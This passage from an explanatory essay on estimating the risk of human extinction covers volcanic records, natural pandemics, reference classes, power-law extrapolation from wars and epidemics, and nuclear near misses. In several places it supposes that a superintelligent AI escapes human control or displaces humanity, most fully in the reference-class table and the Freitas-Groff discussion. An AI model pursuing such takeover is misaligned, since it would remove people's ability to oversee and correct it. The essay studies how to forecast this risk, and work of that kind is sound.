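Later work supports this reading. In *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years* (2023), Wolff, Burke and colleagues counted sulfate peaks in an Antarctic ice core. The largest peak that could be Toba's ranks only 16th in the record, so another eruption in that time may have affected the climate more than Toba did. Wolff and colleagues caution that they need other cores to confirm this, because the amount of sulfate from one eruption can vary greatly between nearby sites.

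The ice core also bears on the assumption of a constant hazard, because large eruptions occurred at a nearly steady rate over the 200,000 years, with no increase when the ice sheets melted. For eruptions at least roughly a tenth the size of a supereruption, the core shows a rate of 0.78 per thousand years, almost the same as the 0.8 that Rougier and colleagues estimated from deposits on land. It gives no separate rate for supereruptions, so the 17,000-year figure still depends on a handful of known cases, a curve fitted through smaller eruptions, and an allowance for large ones that geologists have yet to identify.

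### When people change the hazard

The bounds apply only to hazards that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, which rules out nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Some hazards are hard to classify. A country could mistake a small asteroid exploding overhead for a nuclear attack and retaliate. A natural disease that would once have wiped out only a local population could spread much further through modern travel.

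Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite Manheim's *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* (2018) for the disease example. Earlier analysts had inferred from the near absence of catastrophic natural pandemics that such events are rare. Manheim objects that they ignored selection biases in the historical record and changes in the underlying risk, and concludes that the probability is more uncertain than they thought.

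Even so, the long record is useful for judging claims about disease. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if the annual chance of extinction from a natural disease were more than 1 in 1,000, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 on their most cautious bound, and by at least 870 on their tightest. Anyone who claims the risk is that high should be able to explain what caused the increase.

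Research on outbreaks gives some reason to expect an increase, though a much smaller one. *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, a page from the Duke-NUS medical school in Singapore, describes a study that put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza at between 0.3% and 1.9% a year, varying over the period it covered. The study also projects that outbreaks of new diseases will become about three times as likely. However, Big Think's *Increased air travel may decrease the chances of a global pandemic* describes research, mostly by Oxford academics, suggesting that frequent travel may reduce the impact of deadly strains by exposing people to milder ones.

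Published estimates of the risk of extinction from natural pandemics are low. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, in which the median estimate was 0.05% by 2100. This is consistent with the 1-in-87,000 bound, which allows a risk of about 0.1% over those 92 years. But it is almost five times what the tightest bound allows. Respondents who accepted the tightest bound and still answered 0.05% would have had to believe that modern life had made natural disease several times more dangerous.

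Baum extends the objection to nearly all natural hazards. He accepts that the hazards have probably stayed about the same, since it would be an odd coincidence if asteroids or volcanoes became more dangerous just as civilisation appeared. But he argues that the way people live has changed. A modern economy depends on global trade and infrastructure, which a large eruption could disrupt and which foragers 100,000 years ago did not have.

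The argument is stronger for the collapse of civilisation than for extinction. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, so the same method, at a relative likelihood of 0.1, gives a bound of 1 in 4,300 a year, or about 1.7% by 2100. Modern global civilisation is too young for the method to give a useful bound. Extinction is much harder to bring about. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People who depend on global trade might starve after an eruption, but it is less clear why fishing and farming communities everywhere would die out too.

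Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude, partly from a rough calculation about the Cuban Missile Crisis, that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they concede that estimates of man-made risk are far more speculative. If their 1-in-87,000 bound is right, natural hazards at their historical rates could account for at most 0.085 percentage points of the XPT generalists' median of 1% by 2100. More than nine-tenths of that 1% would have to come from man-made hazards, or from natural ones that people have made worse.

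## Choosing a reference class for man-made extinction

The bounds on natural extinction come from 200,000 years of human survival, nearly all of them without nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. For man-made extinction, a forecaster could still use that whole record, use only the years since 1945, or count something other than years. Under Laplace's rule, the choice between the first two changes the forecast by a factor of almost 1,300. The chance of extinction by 2100 is 0.037% based on the 200,000-year record and 47% based on the 81 years since 1945, though both counts are accurate.

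This is an example of the *reference class problem*. Any event belongs to many classes, and the frequency of the outcome can differ between them. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs with other 50-year-olds, other smokers and other runners, and these groups die at different rates. The logician John Venn wrote about the problem in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

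Many philosophers have seen the reference class problem as a problem only for the theory that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the rival theories have their own versions of it, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. A forecaster who calls a 1% estimate a personal judgment still has to decide which facts should shape it, and *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) treats this as the real difficulty.

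Insurers can manage the reference class problem because they make many predictions and can check which groupings of drivers forecast claims best. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), statistical tools can keep the problem small across many predictions but can't solve it for an individual one. Extinction is an individual case, and nobody could check the forecast afterwards.

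### Six candidate classes

The table lists six classes a forecaster might use. The first two forecasts come from Laplace's rule. Most of the figures for technologies and species come from *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), which collects reference classes for the danger from AI more capable than humans. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and dependent on many subjective choices.

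| Class | What a forecaster counts | What it implies | Why it may not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years, no extinctions | 0.037% by 2100 | The main man-made hazards are less than a century old |
| Years since 1945 | 81 years, no extinctions | 47% by 2100 | The record is so short that the prior largely determines the answer |
| Powerful new technologies | Inventions that looked threatening, no extinctions | 0.6% to 6.3% for a new one over 50 years | People disagree about which inventions looked threatening |
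| Past predictions of doom | Forecasts of the end of the world, none correct | About 1% for the next forecast after 100 failures, 0.1% after 1,000 | The forecasts had very different grounds, and nobody could have recorded a correct one |
| Species displaced by a more capable species | Large animals lost after humans arrived | 50%, or 6% or 0.1% after adjustments | The losses all trace back to one species, and the comparison applies only to AI |
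| Collapsed civilisations | Societies that broke down | A high chance of eventual collapse, no human extinctions | People survived every collapse |

The first two forecasts cover a fixed period, while the figure for technologies applies to a single invention. Turning that figure into a forecast for 2100 requires guessing how many threatening inventions are still to come. If there are ten, and each has an independent 0.6% chance of causing extinction, the total risk is about 6%. At 6.3% each, it is about 48%.

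The range for technologies depends mostly on how finely the forecaster divides them. Freitas-Groff uses Jeffreys' prior, which gives the next invention a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of causing extinction after n inventions that did not. The bottom of his range corresponds to about 80 past inventions and the top to about seven. He counted both individual inventions and broader categories. Grouping inventions into categories raises the forecast because it leaves fewer cases, but it doesn't change how dangerous the next invention is.

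The three figures for species come from a single set of extinctions. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out within some thousands of years of humans reaching them. Humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Dividing the one-half figure by eight gives an average of 6% per great ape species, and dividing it by roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. Someone who thinks that only humans are intelligent in the relevant way will use the one-half figure, and someone who thinks chimpanzees are too will use one of the others.

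Using collapsed civilisations as the reference class changes the outcome being counted from extinction to collapse. The Western Roman Empire fell and the Classic Maya abandoned many of their cities, but people went on living in both regions. Counting such cases could show how often complex societies fail. A forecaster of extinction would also need the chance that a collapse kills everyone, and no historical collapse has done that.

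### Reference class tennis

With so many classes available, each side in an argument can pick one that supports its view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He was arguing about what would happen if an AI could improve itself. One commenter had classed this idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to earlier jumps in growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, which suggest a much bigger break with the past.

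Yudkowsky points out that whichever of these predictions came true, people could say afterwards that the event had belonged to the matching class all along. The same can happen with extinction, so the eventual outcome doesn't help anyone choose a class today. If nuclear war kills everyone in 2060, the years since 1945 will have been the better guide, and if nothing happens by 2100, the 200,000-year record will seem better.

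Yudkowsky accepts reference classes for ordinary questions. He cites Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. They had also said that they usually finished one day before, so their past would have given a better forecast than their plans. He compares predicting the next essay to drawing another ball from the same barrel, because the past essays are about as similar to the next one as they are to each other. He thinks the invention of farming is too different from self-improving AI to be a useful reference class for it, and would rather reason about causes, even if that supports only weak and vague predictions.

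Yudkowsky (2005) and Hanson (2005) argued about how to choose a reference class in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an exchange on a mailing list about future technology. Yudkowsky said that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson replied by suggesting the class of events that someone had predicted and described as unprecedented. A researcher could check how many of them happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson could guess what this class would show before collecting any data. He asked why Hanson didn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N.

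Hanson accepted that leaving out data because of how it would move the result can introduce bias. But he argued that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement", since inside views are so often bad, and noted that simple linear models often do better than expert intuition. This is a good reason to look at reference classes before trusting a detailed story about how the world will end, but a weaker reason to trust any particular class. Researchers learned that simple models beat intuition on some tasks by comparing both with what happened, which nobody has done for extinction.

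Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an outside view. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Kokotajlo lists things he had heard people call by that name, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. He estimated that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. He worries that calling the other methods outside views gives them the good reputation of reference classes, which they haven't earned. He still likes reference classes, but he separates them from analogies, which can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, the comparison with animals that humans wiped out is closer to an analogy.

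A later reviewer of the essay disagreed with Kokotajlo's proposal to stop using the term "outside view". The reviewer found the distinction between inside and outside views very useful and thought it would be enough to ask people what they meant. Kokotajlo called this more moderate advice sensible but stood by his own. For forecasts of extinction, asking seems to be enough. If someone says the outside view makes extinction unlikely, asking which cases they counted will usually show whether they counted any.

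Freitas-Groff thinks the complaint about reference class tennis is fair but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them at least shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. For example, he finds that the more weight forecasters give to the effect of humans on other animals, the more worried about AI they should be. Comparing classes this way helps the two sides see what they disagree about, though it doesn't settle who is right.

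### Who has to make the case

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that those who warn of a large risk should carry the burden of proof. He argues that claims of significant near-term existential risk from AI or engineered pathogens are not very plausible to begin with, and that their defenders haven't offered enough evidence to overcome this. He also objects when defenders respond to criticism by giving such claims a modest-sounding probability, such as 1%, without adding new evidence.

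This burden falls on those who think the risk is high only if the forecaster has chosen the long version of the record of no extinction so far. A forecaster who starts from 0.037% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 27 to reach 1% by 2100, the median of the XPT's generalists, and about 170 to reach the specialists' 6%. A forecaster who starts from 47% would need evidence with a ratio of about 90 in the other direction to come down to 1%.

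A ratio of 27 isn't enormous; the flood warning in the hypothetical town had a ratio of 20. But the town's authorities knew how often their warnings came before floods and how often before dry weeks. Nobody has such figures for an argument that engineered pathogens will kill everyone, so it is hard to say whether the argument deserves a ratio of 27 or 2.

Thorstad's critics reply that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible, and that neither side should treat its own prior as the default. They also point out that an unlikely event, such as a house fire, can still be probable enough to insure against. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. His view doesn't help much with forecasts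 for 2100, because even a minute annual risk adds up over a billion years. Someone could agree with him and still think that extinction this century is extremely unlikely.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. They accept that suitability is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% with a different set of past accidents, which insurers can tolerate. A Greek exit from the eurozone is harder to classify, because it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They think extinction from AI resembles past events far less than a Greek exit does. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents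 that killed many people as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these show whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They contrast this with asteroids. No asteroid has wiped out humanity either, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to help estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nuclear war falls between the two cases because physicists can calculate much of what the bombs would do, but not the chance that someone will launch them.

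Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates, and that anyone who wants them to must justify the numbers. They also claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident about what restrictions would do to it. The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect most of their argument. They put the burden on supporters of restrictions because they think a state needs good reasons to limit people's freedom, and this doesn't require the risk to be low.

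Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also counts against Thorstad's. If no past cases resemble extinction from AI, counting past cases can't justify either a low prior or a high one. A sceptic who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would have to defend a low prior in some other way, perhaps by arguing that many separate things would have to go wrong for AI to kill everyone.

### Proposed rules for choosing

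One proposal is to choose past cases that share causes with the event. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Steinhardt finds three main causes of past mass deaths and extinctions: large natural events, new organisms that copy themselves, and coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power. He argues that a new technology is more alarming if it resembles one of these causes. Engineered pathogens and AI systems, for example, can copy themselves. He doesn't find novelty alone alarming, since many technologies have appeared and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition.

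This rule would exclude predictions by people whose names end in N. It also gives a reason to set aside most of the 200,000-year record, because, as *Extinction of the human species* notes, human activities have created new threats. But a forecaster needs the inside view to know which causes matter. Steinhardt includes both world wars in his list of catastrophes and classes them as wars, but someone else could class them as cases in which new weapons helped to kill tens of millions of people.

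Even cases with the same cause can have very different outcomes. Steinhardt's figures show that Africa lost about 5% of its larger mammal species between roughly 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, while Australia and its neighbouring islands lost 67%. He follows a review that attributes most of the losses outside Eurasia to humans, with a changing climate contributing. African mammals had evolved alongside humans and had time to develop defences. People would meet a superhuman AI suddenly, as the Australian animals met humans, but unlike those animals, they would have designed what they met. We can't tell from the rule which of these facts matters more.

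Reichenbach's advice also requires a class large enough to provide reliable statistics. For man-made extinction, this conflicts with his advice to choose a narrow class. Under Laplace's rule, a forecast as low as 1% by 2100 requires a record of about 7,300 years without an extinction. Any class limited to modern times will therefore produce a high forecast, no matter how safe the modern world is. Someone who cares mainly about engineered pathogens might start the count in 1973, when scientists first spliced genes from one organism into another. That record is more relevant than the one from 1945, but it is shorter, so the forecast rises from 47% to 58%. A larger class would reduce the influence of the prior, but only by adding years in which the hazard didn't exist.

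Another safeguard is to choose the class before knowing what it will show. This addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about analogies that people pick to support a conclusion. It works well when the data haven't been collected yet. For example, an analyst could commit to counting delays on all bridges over a certain length before looking any up. Forecasters of extinction can't easily do this, because they already know that no class made up of years of human history contains an extinction, and that a longer record gives a lower risk. Two people who disagree could instead agree on a class, or ask someone with no stake in the answer to choose one. That would make a biased choice less likely, but the class could still be irrelevant even if it was chosen honestly.

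Averaging avoids having to choose one class, but the result depends heavily on the type of average. For 0.037% and 47%, the ordinary average is 24%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated here by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, which gives about 1.8%. Across all his classes, Freitas-Groff gets a 3.75% chance of extinction within fifty years with a weighted ordinary average and 0.03% with a geometric one. The ordinary average stays close to the highest estimates, while very low estimates have much more influence on the geometric one. The geometric average would fall to zero if any class had a frequency of zero, so he replaces each zero with the next-lowest figure.

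The average also depends on which classes are included. Suppose a forecaster adds two more versions of the long human record, one starting with the 315,000-year-old fossil from Morocco and one with the split from the Neanderthals. The ordinary average falls from 24% to 12%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about nuclear weapons or pathogens. Freitas-Groff gives less weight to classes that largely repeat each other and more to those he finds convincing. This is sensible, but it reintroduces the judgment that averaging was supposed to replace. Kokotajlo objects to a similar habit of weighting inside and outside views by intuition, and says that the forecasting tournaments don't support it.

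In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman instead suggests using several classes as a check, which he guesses is what Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford expert on the method, would advise. If the classes give similar answers, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking." The classes for man-made extinction give very different answers, partly because they cover different hazards. The animals that humans wiped out may be relevant to AI but not to nuclear war. A forecaster can take the hazards one at a time, look for the best class for each, and combine the results. With independent risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the chance that at least one of them causes extinction is about 3.5%. This avoids averaging unrelated cases, but the forecaster still needs a source for each of the three numbers.

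## Extrapolating from smaller disasters and near misses

Forecasters can look for those numbers in the record of disasters that fell far short of extinction. Hundreds of wars and epidemics have killed thousands or millions of people. A forecaster can measure how much rarer disasters become as they get deadlier, then assume the pattern continues up to disasters that kill everyone. Astronomers do much the same with asteroid impacts.

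### Extending the curve

Researchers who study wars and epidemics usually fit a *power law*. Let X be the number of deaths in a disaster and x₀ the smallest number that counts. The chance that a disaster kills more than x people is then

P(X > x | X > x₀) = (x/x₀)^(−a)

The *tail exponent* a determines how fast the chance of a disaster falls as the death toll rises. Disasters ten times as deadly are ten times as rare if a = 1, and about three times as rare if a = 0.5.

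In an invented example, disasters that kill at least 1 million people happen 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. One that killed 8 billion would be 8,000 times as deadly as the smallest of these. If a = 0.5, about 1.1% of the disasters reach that size, which gives 0.11% a year and a 7.9% chance of at least one by 2100. If a = 1, only 1 in 8,000 does, which gives 0.00125% a year and a 0.09% chance by 2100. The count of past disasters is the same in both cases, so the roughly 90-fold difference comes entirely from the value of a, which is uncertain.

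### Wars

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the mid-20th century that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, ranging from 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. A later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), reports that a power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths. The exponent is about 1.53 ± 0.07 for the probability density, which corresponds to 0.53 for the probability that a war exceeds a given size. In his model, the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century.

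A forecaster can extend this curve mathematically to 8 billion deaths. Wars above the threshold began about 0.28 times a year, and at a = 0.53 about 0.06% of them would reach that size. That gives a 1.3% chance of such a war by 2100. Moving the exponent by 0.07 in either direction gives a range of 0.5% to 3.4%. These results are close to the XPT generalists' median of 1%, but they don't support it, because the data count battle deaths and far fewer than 8 billion people are soldiers.

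Clauset extrapolated the curve to a war with a billion battle deaths and got a median waiting time of 1,339 years, with a range from about 400 to 11,000. He told Nautilus that nobody should use such figures as predictions. He used the result to test whether the statistics of war could have been the same throughout history, and concluded that they couldn't, because people have fought for thousands of years without a war that large. But the world's population didn't reach a billion until about 1800, so the absence of such a war may show only that the curve ignores population size.

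The extrapolation also assumes that wars will keep starting at the same rate. Wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Some scholars see this "long peace" as a lasting change. Clauset simulated histories without such a change, and 62% of them contained a 64-year stretch with as few large wars as 1940 to 2003. According to the University of Colorado Boulder (2018), the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. A statistics blog at the University of Oslo used the same data and reached partly different conclusions.

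Clauset accepts that any test is weak with so few large wars, so his result is compatible with a real fall in the risk. The extinction forecast depends more on the exponent than on whether that risk has fallen. Halving the rate of wars halves the forecast, whereas raising the exponent by 0.07 cuts it by more than 60%.

### A limit on the number of deaths

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses a much longer record of 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths, including civilians. The estimated tail exponent is about 0.67. Any exponent below 1 implies an infinite average death toll, because very large wars don't become rare fast enough to offset their size. Cirillo and Taleb point out that this is impossible, since a war can't kill more people than are alive.

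Their solution is to stretch the scale before fitting the curve. If y is the number of deaths, L the smallest number that counts and H the world population, they replace y with

z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L))

One analysis of past wars transforms the death tolls before fitting a curve to them. If H is the world population, a toll of 1% of humanity hardly changes, half becomes about 0.69H, 99% becomes 4.6H, and everyone becomes infinity. The result of the fit is then converted back to deaths. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, this gives an average of 37 million, compared with a plain average of 18 million for the recorded conflicts. The analysis concludes that past wars make the danger look smaller than it is.

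This works for the average, but it doesn't help much with extinction. Because the formula places the death of everyone at infinity, its probability is exactly zero regardless of the data. The probability of killing more than 99% of people is a little under 40% of what the unstretched curve gives for killing everyone. Both results follow from the choice of formula. The deadliest conflict in the data relative to world population, the Three Kingdoms wars in China, killed 19%, so the curve can't be checked against data beyond that point.

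The old death tolls are also very uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb refitted the curve with tolls drawn at random between historians' lowest and highest estimates, and again with some of the wars removed, and the exponent barely changed. This is good evidence that scattered errors don't distort the exponent, but weaker evidence about errors that many records share, such as exaggerating the largest massacres. How historians group events into wars also affects the tail. The Mongol invasions, for example, count as one enormous conflict, and Cirillo and Taleb admit that any rule for splitting them up would be arbitrary.

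### Why the pattern might stop

A forecaster would have more reason to trust the curve if the same process produced both small and large wars. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that might do this. It compares each year's battle deaths with the previous year's in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. In civil wars, the toll was unchanged in 44% of these comparisons, partly because the data often spread a total evenly over several years. Otherwise, deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall to a tenth. A few large rises in a row can turn an ordinary war into a huge one without any special cause.

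However, civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, which helps explain why so few grow as large as wars between states. Clauset and colleagues did not find this pattern in wars between states, but they had only 97 yearly changes to study, none from a war as large as the Second World War. A war that had killed half of humanity would have destroyed many of the armies and factories needed to continue it, so escalation would probably slow, though we can't tell from past wars by how much.

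### Epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and treatments cut many later epidemics short. For the 182 with a known death toll, they calculated *intensity*, the number of deaths divided by the world population and by the epidemic's duration in years. The intensities of very different diseases fit a single curve, with a tail exponent of 0.71.

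The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, so Marani and colleagues let the rate change over time instead of using a single average, and keep the curve for epidemic intensity fixed. The 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. Around 1918, an epidemic at least that intense had a 1.1% chance of occurring each year, or once in 91 years. At the rate of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019, it would occur once in 400 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which Marani and colleagues consider possible within decades, it would occur once in 127 years.

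Intensity has no upper limit, since a disease that killed everyone in six months would score twice as high as one that took a year. Marani and colleagues chose it partly to avoid the problem that Cirillo and Taleb had with a finite population. But a forecaster of extinction has to turn intensity back into deaths, which requires guessing how long the epidemic lasts. In a conference summary, Marani and colleagues assume that a vaccine takes a year to arrive, and estimate that a pandemic killing most of humanity now happens more often than once in 12,000 years, which implies a probability of at least 0.6% by 2100. To kill half of humanity in a year, an epidemic would have to be almost 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme event in their data.

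### From billions of deaths to extinction

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) use what they call a "naive power law extrapolation" to estimate the risk of human extinction. For bioterrorism, they take an exponent of 0.5 from past research on biological and chemical attacks and assume one attack a year. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then (5 billion)^(−0.5), or 0.0014%. They assume that one in ten attacks of that size would lead to extinction, for instance by causing society to break down. This gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million per year, or 0.01% by 2100.

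For biological warfare, they use an exponent of 0.41 and assume one new war every two years. They also assume that a tenth of wars killing more than 5 billion people would do so with biological weapons, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 5 in 10 million per year, or about 0.004% by 2100. Even under these assumptions, the figure looks too low, because raising 5 billion to the power −0.41 starts the curve at wars that kill one person. If the wars in the data each killed at least 1,000 people, as Clauset's did, the curve should start at 1,000, which makes the risk about 17 times as high.

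Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and they regard this model as conservative because the historical data leave out future biotechnology. In the 2008 Oxford survey, whose answers they call highly subjective, the median estimate for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 was 2%, about 200 times their figure for terrorism. The extrapolation has a different weakness: it goes far beyond the data. They cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. Those letters killed five people, a billionth of the 5 billion deaths in the forecast.

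The assumed one in ten is the most important number in the calculation, and no data support it. The power law alone would give a much higher probability. With an exponent of 0.5, about 79% of disasters that killed 5 billion people would go on to kill all 8 billion, as would 71% of those that killed 4 billion. This is because a power law depends only on ratios, so a disaster that has killed 4 billion people is as likely to reach 8 billion as one that has killed 4,000 is to reach 8,000.

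It would almost certainly be harder for a disease to kill everyone than to kill most people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that it would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and escape every countermeasure. Evolution also tends to work against germs that are both very deadly and very contagious. The Western Abenaki, a native people of north-eastern North America, lost 98% of their population after contact with European diseases, one of the worst losses on record. The same loss worldwide would leave 160 million people alive. But disease did wipe out a species of rat on Christmas Island, and someone designing a pathogen could try to combine traits that rarely occur together in nature.

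War has a similar gap. Blast and fire could kill hundreds of millions of people in the countries under attack, but they wouldn't reach a farming village on another continent. Killing the people there would take something else, such as several years without harvests. The frequency of ordinary wars is poor evidence about whether that would happen, so a forecaster needs to estimate its probability separately, probably from climate and food research.

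### Counting near misses

Forecasters can't fit a curve to nuclear wars, because countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, in 1945. They can count crises instead. The annual risk of extinction from nuclear war is the number of crises per year, times the chance that a crisis becomes a nuclear war, times the chance that the war kills everyone.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a rough calculation of this kind for the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and one in two. If a nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone through nuclear winter, the risk of extinction that year was between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 2,000. That is more than four times their most cautious bound on the annual risk of natural extinction, and more than 250 times their tightest one.

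The comparison is between the most dangerous year of the nuclear age and a long-run average. If 1962 was the only crisis of its kind since 1945, averaging its risk over 81 years gives between 1 in 243,000 and 1 in 162,000 a year. That is below the 1-in-87,000 bound for natural extinction, though still above the tightest bound. The calculation would show that nuclear weapons are more dangerous than nature only if there had been more crises like 1962, or if a nuclear war had more than a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. Kennedy's odds are also one participant's impression of a single event, and nobody can check their accuracy.

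In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman estimated how often crises like the Cuban missile crisis occur. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off such a crisis, of which one did, for a rate of 2% a year. He then assumed a 10% to 50% chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same chance that this use escalates to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance of full-scale war each year, or 1.5% to 31% by 2100. Hellman considered this an underestimate of the total risk because it leaves out other routes to war, such as an accidental launch outside a crisis.

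The range is wide because the probabilities of the two escalation steps are judgments, and each widens the range by a factor of five. Eighty-one years without a full-scale nuclear war can't narrow it much, because such a record had a 67% chance of occurring at the top of Hellman's range and a 98% chance at the bottom. Hellman was also estimating the risk of war, not extinction. If 0.1% of full-scale nuclear wars kill everyone, his range implies a 0.0015% to 0.03% chance of extinction by 2100. If 10% do, the chance is about 0.15% to 3%.

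### Does a near miss show fragility or resilience?

By some later accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, persuaded him not to. Some people take this to mean that avoiding nuclear war depended on one man's decision, and they think each new story of this kind should raise the estimated risk. Others take it to mean that the navy's practice of having officers agree before a launch worked, and they think a long series of crises without a war shows that leaders and safeguards are good at preventing one.

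Both are partly right, because a near miss raises the estimated rate of crises and lowers the estimated chance that a crisis ends in war. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks safeguards are equally likely to be strong, with 1% of crises ending in war, or weak, with 20%. After five crises in 81 years without a war, the estimated chance that the next crisis ends in war is 5.9%, and the annual risk of war is 0.36%. An archive then reveals five more crises that ended without war. The estimated chance for the next crisis falls to 3.0%, but crises now seem twice as common, so the annual risk barely changes, to 0.37%.

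A forecaster can learn more from how each crisis ended than from a plain count of crises, which treats them all as equal. If several independent safeguards would each have stopped the war, the case is evidence of resilience. If all but one had failed, or the outcome depended on who was on duty, the chance of war was high even though none followed.

People may be poor at making this distinction. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied it in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), with NASA's space shuttle in mind. Foam had struck shuttles on many flights without disaster before it destroyed Columbia in 2003. In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or survived a fault only because the craft happened to be facing the sun. Participants rated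 the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to drive a simulated Mars rover through a dangerous storm.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) found that people took fewer precautions against the next hazard, such as a hurricane, when they saw a near miss as a disaster that hadn't happened, and more when they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened. For nuclear crises, this suggests that familiarity with past escapes could make officials and forecasters too relaxed, and that vivid retellings could make them too alarmed. The experiments can't show which error is larger for nuclear crises. Dillon and Tinsley wrote the mission scenario and could make luck the reason the mission survived,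 whereas historians still disagree about how much luck there was in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

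## The anthropic shadow: why survival might mislead

The records of wars, eruptions and quiet years behind these forecasts all come from a planet where people survived to keep them. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* compares this with a problem from the Second World War. To decide where to add armour, analysts were counting the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting it where the returning planes had no holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back.

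Someone who estimates the risk of extinction from human history sees only catastrophes that humanity survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes forecasters underestimate how often potentially fatal catastrophes occur. Philosophers call this kind of distortion an *observation selection effect*. The "shadow" refers to the disasters that nobody could find in their own past, because those disasters would have left no observers.

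### A single catastrophe

The argument starts with one possible catastrophe in a fixed stretch of the past, such as a supervolcanic eruption in the last million years. The catastrophe occurs with probability P, and if it does, humans survive with probability Q. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already used this model to discuss life on other planets.

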